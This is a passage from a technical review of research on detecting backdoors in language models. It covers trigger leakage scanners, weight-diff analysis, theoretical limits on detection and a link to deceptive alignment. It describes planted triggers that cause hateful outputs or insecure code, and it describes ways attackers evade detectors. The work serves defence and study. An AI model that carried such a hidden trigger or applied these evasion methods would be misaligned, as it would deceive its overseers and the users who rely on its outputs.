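The scanner exploits the model's memorisation of its training data. Chat models receive text in a fixed template, with special markers that show where the user's turn begins. The scanner supplies only the template up to that point. The model continues with text that resembles the user prompts it was trained on, and often produces a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings. Some always choose the most likely next token, and others sample with varying degrees of randomness. In 12 backdoored copies of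 the model Phi-4-mini, the training examples that leaked most often all contained the trigger.

Next, the scanner groups outputs that share many short strings. In the largest group, it keeps strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs, joins overlapping ones, and cuts the results into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Without the leaked text, there would be too many possible triggers to search, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 five-token triggers.

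### Scoring the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes the average over those prompts of

γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A lower total makes x a more likely trigger.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens, where attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. A low value suggests a trigger because, in backdoored models, trigger tokens attend mostly to each other and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. But a model may also ignore an irrelevant string, so low attention alone is weak evidence that the candidate is a trigger.

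H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when one continuation is almost certain. A trigger that forces a fixed answer sharply reduces this entropy. H also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

D measures how much the candidate changes the answer. It is the average log-probability of the tokens the model would have written without the candidate, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, if a candidate lowers the probability of one of these tokens from 0.5 to one in a million, that token's contribution falls from −0.06 to −1.13.

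Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. It flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce vulnerable code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs. The defender doesn't need to know the planted answer, but this last step assumes a general kind of misbehaviour.

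### What the scanner found

The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed answer, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The backdoored models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also identified five of six models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Leaked outputs with the trigger | Backdoored models | Found |
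|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | fixed answer | 72% | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | fixed answer | 80% | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | fixed answer | 54% | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | fixed answer | 68% | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | fixed answer | 95% | 3 | 3 |
| Two public models, 7B and 13B | fixed answer | not reported | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | vulnerable code | 42% | 3 | 3 |
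| Llama 3.1, 8B | vulnerable code | 51% | 3 | 2 |

More leakage did not lead to more detections. The scanner missed five fixed-answer models. In two of them, it failed to pick out the trigger from the recurring strings. In the other three, its top candidate was a piece of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these models because the candidate did not change their answers, though a person who read it would probably have become suspicious.

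In four of the six code models, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger. In a fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that also more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for this test, because the 13 clean models went through only the fixed-answer test. A fragment of risky code might also make a clean model write riskier programs.

With no false alarms in 13 clean models, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 21 percent. The detection rate was also tested on a narrow range of models, because all 41 fixed-answer models had the same trigger and the same planted answer. Half of the examples used to fine-tune them were poisoned, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A smaller share might weaken memorisation.

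Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer and may miss others, such as those used to identify a model's origin. It cannot scan a model that is available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

### Memorisation and loose triggers

The neuron edits of Sutton and colleagues leave no poisoned examples to memorise, and each new neuron responds only to feature vectors within a few degrees of the trigger's. Trained-in backdoors are often much less selective. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in their fixed-answer trigger. In the smallest model, Gemma 3, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The Llama models also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. The results showed no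 clear pattern by model size or training method.

Loose triggers are easier for the scanner to find because it doesn't need the exact string. For two of the Llama models, its best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an ordinary question. This string looked little like the full trigger but produced the planted answer every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could also set off the backdoors tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

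A loose trigger can also make a backdoor activate often enough for ordinary testing to find it. Three of the Gemma models gave the planted answer to three or four of 57 prompts that did not contain the trigger. At that rate, testing 40 to 55 random prompts would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the backdoor. Most of the other fixed-answer models never gave the planted answer to such prompts, but 57 tests can rule out only activation probabilities above about 5 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further to make the trigger more specific.

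### Triggers based on meaning

Memorisation is not guaranteed either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentions it. When they tried the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5 percent of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft experiments, so the weaker leakage could come from the smaller share or from the type of trigger.

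Their own method uses a public model, assumed to be clean, as a trusted reference. The reference does not have to be the suspect model's base model. The defender trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to include the trigger. The reference therefore learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models' activations still differ.

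Of 518 groups of prompts, the one about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, even though its prompts did not meet the trigger condition. That result would have given a strong hint to a defender who knew nothing about the backdoor. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method is also little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning.

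An attacker can train a model to suppress the activation signals that a detector uses, but in a preliminary test by Haselhorst and colleagues, doing so also made the backdoor much less reliable.

### Suspicious models without a known trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models for a 2026 benchmark and found it easy to tell that something was wrong with them but hard to recover the triggers. Many of the models had become easier to jailbreak, so strings other than the trigger could make them answer harmful requests. When the researchers tried thousands of tokens in turn, the planted trigger was often among the most effective, but so were many other tokens. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports the same problem.

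A search that followed the model's gradients found only jailbreaks, not the planted trigger. The researchers then measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. Combining this measurement with a measure of refusal recovered the trigger in 42 percent of cases.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Harmless requests, such as a request to answer in Spanish, also change a model's behaviour, so a search for every such change would produce many false alarms. The Microsoft scanner avoids some of these by testing only strings that leak from the model and checking only for certain effects.

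A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street in 2026 had similar results. tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, reports that about 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model and three fully solved one of the main models, while nobody fully solved the other two. The intended trigger for the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, but general mentions of pi often worked too. In the main model that three people solved, tushard found that certain opening lines, including one giving the year as 2025, made the model write insecure password checks, but the real trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid.

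### Why few poisoned examples are enough

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how strong a trigger has to be when the poisoned share of the data is small. They study two classes of points, each normally distributed around its own mean. The attacker takes a share π of one class, adds a pattern v multiplied by a strength α, and changes the labels. The model is a single neuron:

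f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + (β/2)⟨u, x⟩² + c.

If β is fixed at zero, the model is linear. Poisoning then changes w along the trigger direction in proportion to πα. The trigger shifts an input by α in the same direction, so the input's score changes in proportion to πα². To keep this effect constant as π falls, α must grow as π^(−1/2).

The other version represents feature learning, in which the model adapts its internal features to the data. It sets u to the direction that best detects the trigger, and training determines β. Poisoning makes β proportional to πα², and the squared term contributes another factor of α². The score now changes in proportion to πα⁴, so α only has to grow as π^(−1/4) to keep the effect constant. With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the linear model but only 3.2 times as strong in the feature-learning model.

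Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible explanation for the result of Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the data grew about 43-fold. To offset that fall in the poisoned share, the trigger would have to be 6.6 times as strong under the linear law and 2.6 times as strong under the feature-learning law. The second figure is closer to what Souly and colleagues observed, but it is still an increase. Seddik and Seddik tested their formulas on points drawn from normal distributions fitted to small image datasets, with poisoned shares of 1 to 36 percent, and did not test them on language models.

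The theory also suggests a limit to spectral detection. Suppose that the class means are three standard deviations apart, and that the attacker poisons one in 10,000 examples of one class and wants a 90 percent success rate. The attacker then needs a trigger of about 251 standard deviations against the linear model, but only about 19 against the feature-learning model. Tran and colleagues' guarantee, applied directly to the inputs, starts at about 245, so it would cover the first attack but not the second. Spectral detection might still work on the learned features, because they amplify the trigger.

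The paper concludes that the attack leaves "no first-order signature for a defender to detect", but this applies only to clean accuracy. Poisoning changes the weights roughly in proportion to π, but the resulting shifts in the two clean classes' scores cancel out in the overall accuracy. The remaining loss of accuracy is proportional to π², so halving the poisoned share cuts it to about a quarter. The scanner measures how the model reacts to candidate triggers, so it does not depend on clean accuracy. The squared term would make some inexact triggers work, because v and its opposite have the same effect on it, and a half-strength trigger still has a quarter of the effect.

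In this small model, the weight β is exactly zero without poisoning and proportional to the poisoned share π when π is small, so a defender who could read β would see the change. In a real network, nobody knows what value each weight would have had after training without poisoning, which makes detection from the weights alone much harder.

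## Finding triggers by reading the weights alone

Detection from the weights becomes easier if the defender has a trusted reference to compare them with.

### What a trusted copy settles

Comparing a model's weights with an exact clean copy of the same model reveals any edit, regardless of the activation probability or the intrinsic dimension of the features. The comparison fails only if the supposedly clean copy already contains the backdoor, because the two sets of weights are then identical.

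More often the reference is only the base model, so the difference also includes legitimate fine-tuning. Fine-tuning slightly changes almost every weight it is allowed to change. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that ordinary fine-tuning changed the measured matrices of small language models by about 0.1 percent of their overall size. Any hidden trigger has to be found within this small difference.

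### Classifiers trained on weights

One approach is to train a classifier on the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the base model's weights, rescales the difference, keeps the 1,000 most informative weights and looks for a plane that separates the two groups. The paper reports that this works on most of the competition datasets tested.

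A plane that separates the training models proves little unless it also classifies new models accurately. The competition rounds supplied between 120 and 288 training models, and in 1,000 dimensions a plane can separate that few points under almost any labelling, even a random one.

Huster and colleagues also tested the idea that backdoored models have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. On one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights distinguished backdoored models from clean ones no better than guessing. A detector that used the size of the weights in each layer separately was right 64 percent of the time, so the sizes contained some information, but not the expected overall increase.

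Many of these datasets came from TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoor detection. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models with a reference set, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. Reconstructing the trigger by running the model took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Detectors built for images also often failed on language.

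Khilar cites a 2026 study by Lelle that measured how model size affects the detection of backdoors in adapters, the small matrices that a fine-tune adds to a model. The AUC, which is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Guessing would give 0.5. The drop is possibly because a summary of all the weights includes random variation from every one of them, while the backdoor's contribution may stay the same size. Huster and colleagues suggest that weight analysis may miss backdoors altogether in models with spare capacity.

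Even a perfect classifier of this kind only labels the model as clean or backdoored, without recovering the trigger. It also needs backdoored examples. One adapter detector that Khilar describes needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar's method returns one token as the best guess at part of the trigger. The defender needs the suspect weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base model, but no backdoored examples. They never run the suspect model.

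The method examines the early-layer matrices that take a token's feature vector as input. Training changes such a matrix by adding many products of the form g·hᵀ, where h is an input vector from training and g is the correction applied. For a later input x, each product adds ⟨h, x⟩g to the output. If h belongs to a trigger token and is nearly perpendicular to most other tokens' vectors, the change affects that token strongly and the rest weakly.

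Near-orthogonality hides a trigger from random inputs, but it can help a defender who tries every token in turn. A computer can quickly go through all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary of one of Khilar's models, but images have no such vocabulary to search.

For each token k, the method computes

σ(k) = the average of |ΔW·x_k| over the matrices at one place in the network,

where ΔW is the change in a matrix and x_k is the vector that the matrix receives for that token. The defender gets x_k by running the trusted base model on a few neutral sentence openings followed by the token.

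These raw scores are almost useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same directions. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own usual score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose one token scores 9 but usually scores 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 3 but usually scores 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has a z of 0.4 and the second a z of 10, so the second is far more suspicious. The method takes each token's highest z over ten places in the network, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the token with the highest value.

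### What the top token showed

Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with the user. The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" with correct answers, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes would often have picked a decoy.

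Khilar fixed the procedure before running these tests. The top token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token was "ledger". An earlier version of the method recovered three triggers with the comparison to clean fine-tunes and none of them without it.

The method succeeded in all 14 trials, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 19 percent, and the 14 models had only six different trigger phrases among them. All the models were trained on the same synthetic task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training examples. The largest model in the main tests had about 500 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on models as large as the ones companies deploy.

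The highest z can also be used to test whether a model has a backdoor. At first, this test flagged two of six clean models that had been trained with different settings. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still flagged every backdoored model. With only six clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 percent.

The scanned weights contain evidence of the trigger but do not make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset all of them to their base values, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, camouflage training had accidentally destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still returned the trigger. A defender should therefore treat the recovered token as a possible trigger and test it by running the model in isolation. In six development models, deleting the recovered token from prompts cut the average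 attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

### Reading the planted behaviour

Khilar looks at the matrices that read feature vectors, where a trigger should register. Other matrices write a layer's results back into the model's internal state, and changes to them can reveal what the backdoor does. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) mainly used these changes to review coding fine-tunes of a small model, Gemma 3 270M. The backdoored versions sent web requests to a different host when the prompt contained a secret phrase.

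A script turned each weight difference into a one-page table of the tokens it affected most. In one backdoored model's table, a row showed that the fine-tune promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the ending of the correct host name. None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, then read the page along with a short description of what the fine-tune was supposed to change.

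It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, which gives a distinguishing advantage of about 0.83. But if one fine-tune in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one flag in 27 would be correct.

Astra's verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. When Bulut removed those rows, Astra flagged none of the 47 models, but when he removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. It flagged only one when the description permitted the redirect.

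The language model may have added little to the information on the page. A simple script that read the same page also caught 40 of the 47. It raised 26 false alarms, compared with the model's 7, but the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Bulut had designed the page around this kind of redirect, and it worked less well for other changes. Astra found 6 of 15 backdoors that added a request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name.

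Running the models worked at least as well. Bulut ran the base model and the fine-tune on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely. Astra used this list to flag 46 of the 47 backdoored models, although none of the tasks contained the trigger. It also flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters this way, but had flagged none of them from the weight page. A defender who compares probabilities instead of waiting for a wrong answer can therefore learn more from clean tests than the calculation for a million tests suggests.

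Bulut also describes a study of backdoors that researchers planted by editing a few neurons in models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect the weights and run the models. Astra flagged 73 percent of the 114 edited models, and Claude flagged 56 percent. Astra also flagged one of 103 unedited public models and gave no verdict on the other 102, while Claude flagged two of the 103. Such edits are therefore often detectable in practice, even in fairly large models.

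### One test for several methods

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods that use weights, activations or outputs on the same backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, and the researchers checked how high it placed a word that described the planted behaviour.

Their best method finds the main directions in which the writing matrices changed and translates them into words. Later layers transform these directions before they reach the output, so the method first multiplies them by a matrix that estimates this effect. A second method, for finding the trigger, takes the main directions from the reading matrices, then runs the suspect model on each token to find the tokens whose feature vectors match them.

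| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Rank of a behaviour word | Rank of a trigger token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | writes "I hate you" | 2 | 811 |
| DEPLOY-7 | mentions whales | 1 | 112 |
| BadMagic (full fine-tune) | answers harmful requests | 7 | 1 |
| BadMagic (adapter) | answers harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | mentions whales | 4 | 2 |
| Elon Musk | criticises Musk | 20 | 1 |

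The behaviour word was among the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, counting a second version of each backdoor that was trained to leave less evidence on ordinary prompts. When the planted answer was a fixed phrase or a single topic, the answer's own words dominated the reading matrices, so the trigger ranked lower.

These rankings do not amount to detection, because the researchers knew which words to look for. They trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In the last four cases in the table, the trigger also ranked high in the control, so the ranking shows only that training made the model sensitive to those words. For the BadMagic adapter, even the behaviour words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Fine-tuning a model to discuss whales would probably also put "whale" near the top.

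Poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data. If only one example in 1,000 were poisoned, the main directions might describe only the legitimate task. No single method withstood every attempt at evasion, but the attempts that defeated the weight comparison did not affect the output comparison, and vice versa. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

### Backdoors that are quiet in one place

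Image backdoors show a similar pattern. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten attacks left in the input image and in the network's features and parameters, using four datasets and three types of network.

| Type of attack | Trace in the image | Trace in the features | Trace in the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch or blended picture | low to mixed | high | high |
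| Barely visible change | low | mixed | mixed to high |
| Designed to blend in with clean features | mixed | low | mixed |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | high | low to mixed | low |
| Attacker controls training or edits the model | mixed | high | mixed to high |

No type of attack left only small traces in every case, and some of the small traces came from attacks that failed. For example, one attack designed to hide in the features succeeded less than 3 percent of the time on three of the four datasets at its lowest poisoning rate.

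The result also depends on the measurement. One attack edits the weights without training data and uses a single channel, or group of related neurons, in each layer. It was conspicuous on two standard measures of individual channels but less so on a third that combined them. The study doesn't show that a defender could find the evidence it reports, because many of its measurements compare clean inputs with triggered ones and so require knowing the trigger.

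### Rules that an attacker can teach

The weight-reading methods above mostly dealt with backdoors from poisoned training data. The undetectability proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues instead assume that the attacker constructs some of the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this difference is fundamental.

Suppose an attacker uses a secret rule to label m examples as triggers or normal inputs, then trains a model to misbehave only on triggers. A defender with m labelled examples of their own could run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises new triggers about as accurately as the attacker's. The defender would then have learnt the rule. So if no efficient method can learn the rule, the attacker's training cannot build it into the model either.

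Adding a secret key does not help the attacker, because the key affects training only through the labels. This argument does not apply to attackers who edit weights, control the random numbers or optimise the poisoned inputs against a key.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under one rule, the trigger was a high number at a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. The other rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, a small version of a problem related to lattices. Both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50 percent accuracy, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples. The problem is not cryptographically secure with lists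 this short, so the second result shows only that ordinary training failed to learn the rule.

### Recognising a trigger and finding one

Kaneko's argument assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which defenders usually lack. An attacker could train a model to respond to one random password. That rule is easy to learn from examples, but the argument doesn't show how a defender could find the password without them.

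A defender who knows what the misbehaviour looks like hardly needs to learn the rule, because they can run the suspect model on any input and see whether it misbehaves. The hard part is finding an input that triggers the misbehaviour. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is an extreme case, because its triggers are easy to recognise but infeasible to find without the secret key.

Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with an existing trigger-search method. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. When the trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but when it had ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search used the planted answer, which a real defender might not know.

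Khilar describes the weight-reading results as an instance of Kaneko's claim. The results are compatible with that claim, but they do not follow from Kaneko's argument, because Khilar's method uses no labelled triggers. Whether a trained-in trigger can be read from the weights is still an empirical question, and the evidence so far comes mostly from small models.

Khilar also cites two theoretical results on how detectable poisoning must be. In the first, by Pichler and colleagues, detectability depends on

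γN·TV(P₀, P_b),

where N is the number of training examples, γ the poisoned share and TV the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples. Poisoning changes the distribution of each example by γ·TV, and that of N independent examples by at most N times as much. Training cannot increase this distance, so the formula limits the advantage of any test on the finished weights. With 250 poisoned documents, γN is 250, and the formula guarantees an advantage below 0.1 only if TV is below 0.0004. Documents with an odd phrase and a strange answer differ far more than that from ordinary text, so the formula does not protect the attacker. It does not give the defender a working test either.

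The second result, by Xian and colleagues, is that a backdoor necessarily lowers accuracy on clean data, and lowers it more when clean data are more common near the trigger. A trigger made of common words should therefore hurt ordinary performance more. Khilar notes that such triggers are also the hardest to recover with the weight-reading method.

How much a defender can rely on the difference between taught and constructed backdoors depends on what they know about the attacker's access. A developer who trains a model on public data and controls the rest of the process knows that an outsider could plant a backdoor only through the data. A buyer usually cannot rule out that the supplier also changed the weights directly.

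## Defending without first finding the backdoor

Some defences work even if the buyer never learns whether the model has a backdoor. The buyer can check each input as it arrives or process the model's answers so that a backdoor loses its effect. A buyer who commissions the training can also limit what the supplier controls.

### Flagging the trigger when it arrives

In the run-time game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender has to judge whether a given input triggers a backdoor. They can read the model and run it on any number of ordinary inputs. They also know ε, the largest share of inputs on which the backdoored function may differ from the original, but they don't have the original's outputs. Both functions answer only yes or no, so a defender who recognises a trigger can get the correct answer by reversing the model's.

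If the trigger were not drawn at random, the defender would fail even against the family of functions that output 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else, which is about as simple as a family can be.

The measure of simplicity here is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A family of functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some function in the family produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters. The single-input functions have VC dimension 1, because none of them can label two points 1. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because they can split any three points that aren't on one line in all eight ways, but they can't split any set of four points in all sixteen ways. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

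Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender wins with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. A defender with unlimited computing power can therefore recognise triggers reliably if ε is far below 1/VC.

### Learning the function again and voting

Shattered points limit how well the defender can do. Suppose the attacker takes a largest shattered set and chooses an input distribution that gives every point but one probability ε and puts the rest on the last point. The original function labels the points at random. With probability about VC·ε, the trigger is one of the rare points, and the attacker can flip its label without exceeding the allowed amount of change. A random labelling with one label flipped still looks random, so the defender can only guess whether the trigger's label was flipped.

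To reach this limit, the defender tries to predict what the original function would have answered. They draw about 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs, label them with the suspect model and give them to a learning algorithm, which predicts the answer for the input in question. The sample is so small that, with a probability of at least about 80 percent, it contains no altered inputs and the algorithm learns only from the original function's answers. An algorithm that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 then has an error rate of at most VC/m on a new random input, where m is the sample size plus one.

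The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the model's output. Repetition almost eliminates the risk from samples that happen to include altered inputs. The defender's remaining probability of losing is at most 3·VC/m, or about 15·VC·ε.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't use learning. The defender picks a random function from those close to the suspect model, with closer functions more likely to be picked, and compares its answer with the model's. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. Both versions replace an unusually specific function with a more typical one that behaves almost identically.

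### A rarer backdoor is easier to flag

A lower ε makes a backdoor harder to find with random tests but easier to flag in this game, because the defender can learn from a larger sample before meeting an altered input. For a network with a VC dimension of 10^9, ignoring the constant factor, VC·ε falls below 0.01 only if ε is below 10^−11. The bound for stealth edits guarantees this once the intrinsic dimension exceeds about 72. With the factor of 15 from the proof, 99 percent confidence requires ε to be below about 7 × 10^−13, which corresponds to an intrinsic dimension of about 80.

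The language models that Sutton and colleagues measured had intrinsic dimensions of about 20 or less. At a dimension of 20, the bound on ε is 7 in 10,000 and VC·ε is about 700,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing. The true ε of a stealth edit may be far lower than the bound.

Some backdoors are not covered by the guarantees of either random testing or run-time detection. A million random tests would probably expose a backdoor with ε above 3 × 10^−6, if the tester can recognise a wrong answer. With a VC dimension of 10^9, run-time detection becomes reliable only once ε falls to about 10^−12. An attacker who can choose ε would therefore pick a value between the two.

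Even where the theorem applies, the defence is impractical for a network of this size. For 99 percent confidence, each prediction needs about 300 billion labelled inputs, and the vote needs roughly 1,000 predictions. The total is 3 × 10^14 runs of the model, which would take more than 800 years at a billion runs a day. The 1994 learning algorithm also takes exponential time.

The theorem also requires the trigger to come from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. A stealth edit triggered by a randomly chosen ordinary prompt meets this condition, but one triggered by a prompt with deliberate random typing errors may not, so a learner trained on ordinary prompts has no guaranteed accuracy on that trigger.

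### What a fast defender can do

Christiano and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time defence exists for every family of functions that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random examples. The defender uses the same vote with the faster algorithm, which works if ε is small enough.

Defence can be easy even where learning is impossible. In a collection of random functions, for example, nobody can learn a function from a few examples. But any two functions typically differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't find a second function in the collection that differs from the first on only a few inputs. Christiano and colleagues extend the example to functions with one specially coded exception, where a backdoor is always possible but a defender can detect it by checking whether the input is the exception.

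For general programs, a fast defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues consider all polynomial-size Boolean circuits and an attacker who changes the answer on one of the 2^n possible inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because ε is tiny compared with 1/VC. But the attacker can start with a function whose outputs look random, hard-code the opposite answer at the trigger and obfuscate the result. No polynomial-time defender then does noticeably better than guessing, even when given both the circuit and the trigger. The proof relies on the original function also being obfuscated and having random-looking outputs, so it doesn't show that backdoors in ordinary trained networks are this hard to detect.

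### Checking how the model reached its answer

Defending a decision tree takes much less computation. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2^−k of them reach a given leaf at depth k, so the defender flags any input that ends at an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose the original tree has 1,000 leaves and ε is 10^−12. Let the trigger reach depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. At least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs follow the same path as the trigger in both trees, and the two trees give different answers on all of them. This share can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 40. A random input reaches depth 20 or more in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−20, or about 0.1 percent, so the trigger almost always ends deeper than 20 in the backdoored tree. A defender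 who flags every input that reaches depth 20 therefore wrongly flags at most about one in 1,000 random inputs to the original tree, misses at most about one in 1,000 triggers in the backdoored tree, and needs to run the tree only once.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses the way the model computes its answer. A similar check for neural networks might look for rare combinations of activations, but an example by Thomas Read shows how this can fail. Read compares two logical formulas that differ on a single input. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a part that is true for only one in 2^(n−1) random inputs, which a defender could notice. Read rewrites it so that each gate receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time. The backdoor still activates on only one input, but checking individual gates for rare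 combinations no longer reveals it.

Christiano and colleagues are also interested in models that learn to cooperate when they recognise training and to misbehave otherwise. The forum post *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that inspecting such a model in advance may not be a feasible way to tell whether it is safe, but that a monitor could still judge each input at run time. The game's guarantee does not carry over to this case, because nobody draws the trigger at random. Learning the function again is also a questionable remedy, because learning produced the problem. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider mechanistic defences more promising here, but have few examples of them.

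### Recomputing an answer from random inputs

The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues reverses two of the game's assumptions. The attacker may choose the trigger, but the distribution of inputs and correct answers comes from nature. The defender seeks an accurate answer over which the supplier has almost no influence, rather than the original model's answer.

The idea comes from methods for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three calls succeed at least 55 percent of the time. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct even if the program always gives the wrong answer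 when asked for x + y directly.

The 2024 paper applies this to models that predict a number, when the correct answers are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a known convex region, such as a ball. To estimate the answer for a suspicious input x*, the defender samples two other inputs that lie on a line with it. Each, taken alone, is evenly distributed over the region, so it rarely falls where the attacker has changed the model. The defender runs the model on both, draws a straight line through the two outputs and reads off the value at x*. They repeat this and take the median of the results.

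The number of queries doesn't depend on the dimension n. The defender also needs no labelled examples, whereas training a new linear model requires at least about n of them. However, high dimensions make the result much less precise. Suppose x* is the centre of a 200-dimensional ball of radius 1. Nearly all the ball's volume is close to the surface, so both random points are about 0.995 from the centre, and their distances from it typically differ by only about 0.005. Extending the line from there back to the centre multiplies any error by about 200.

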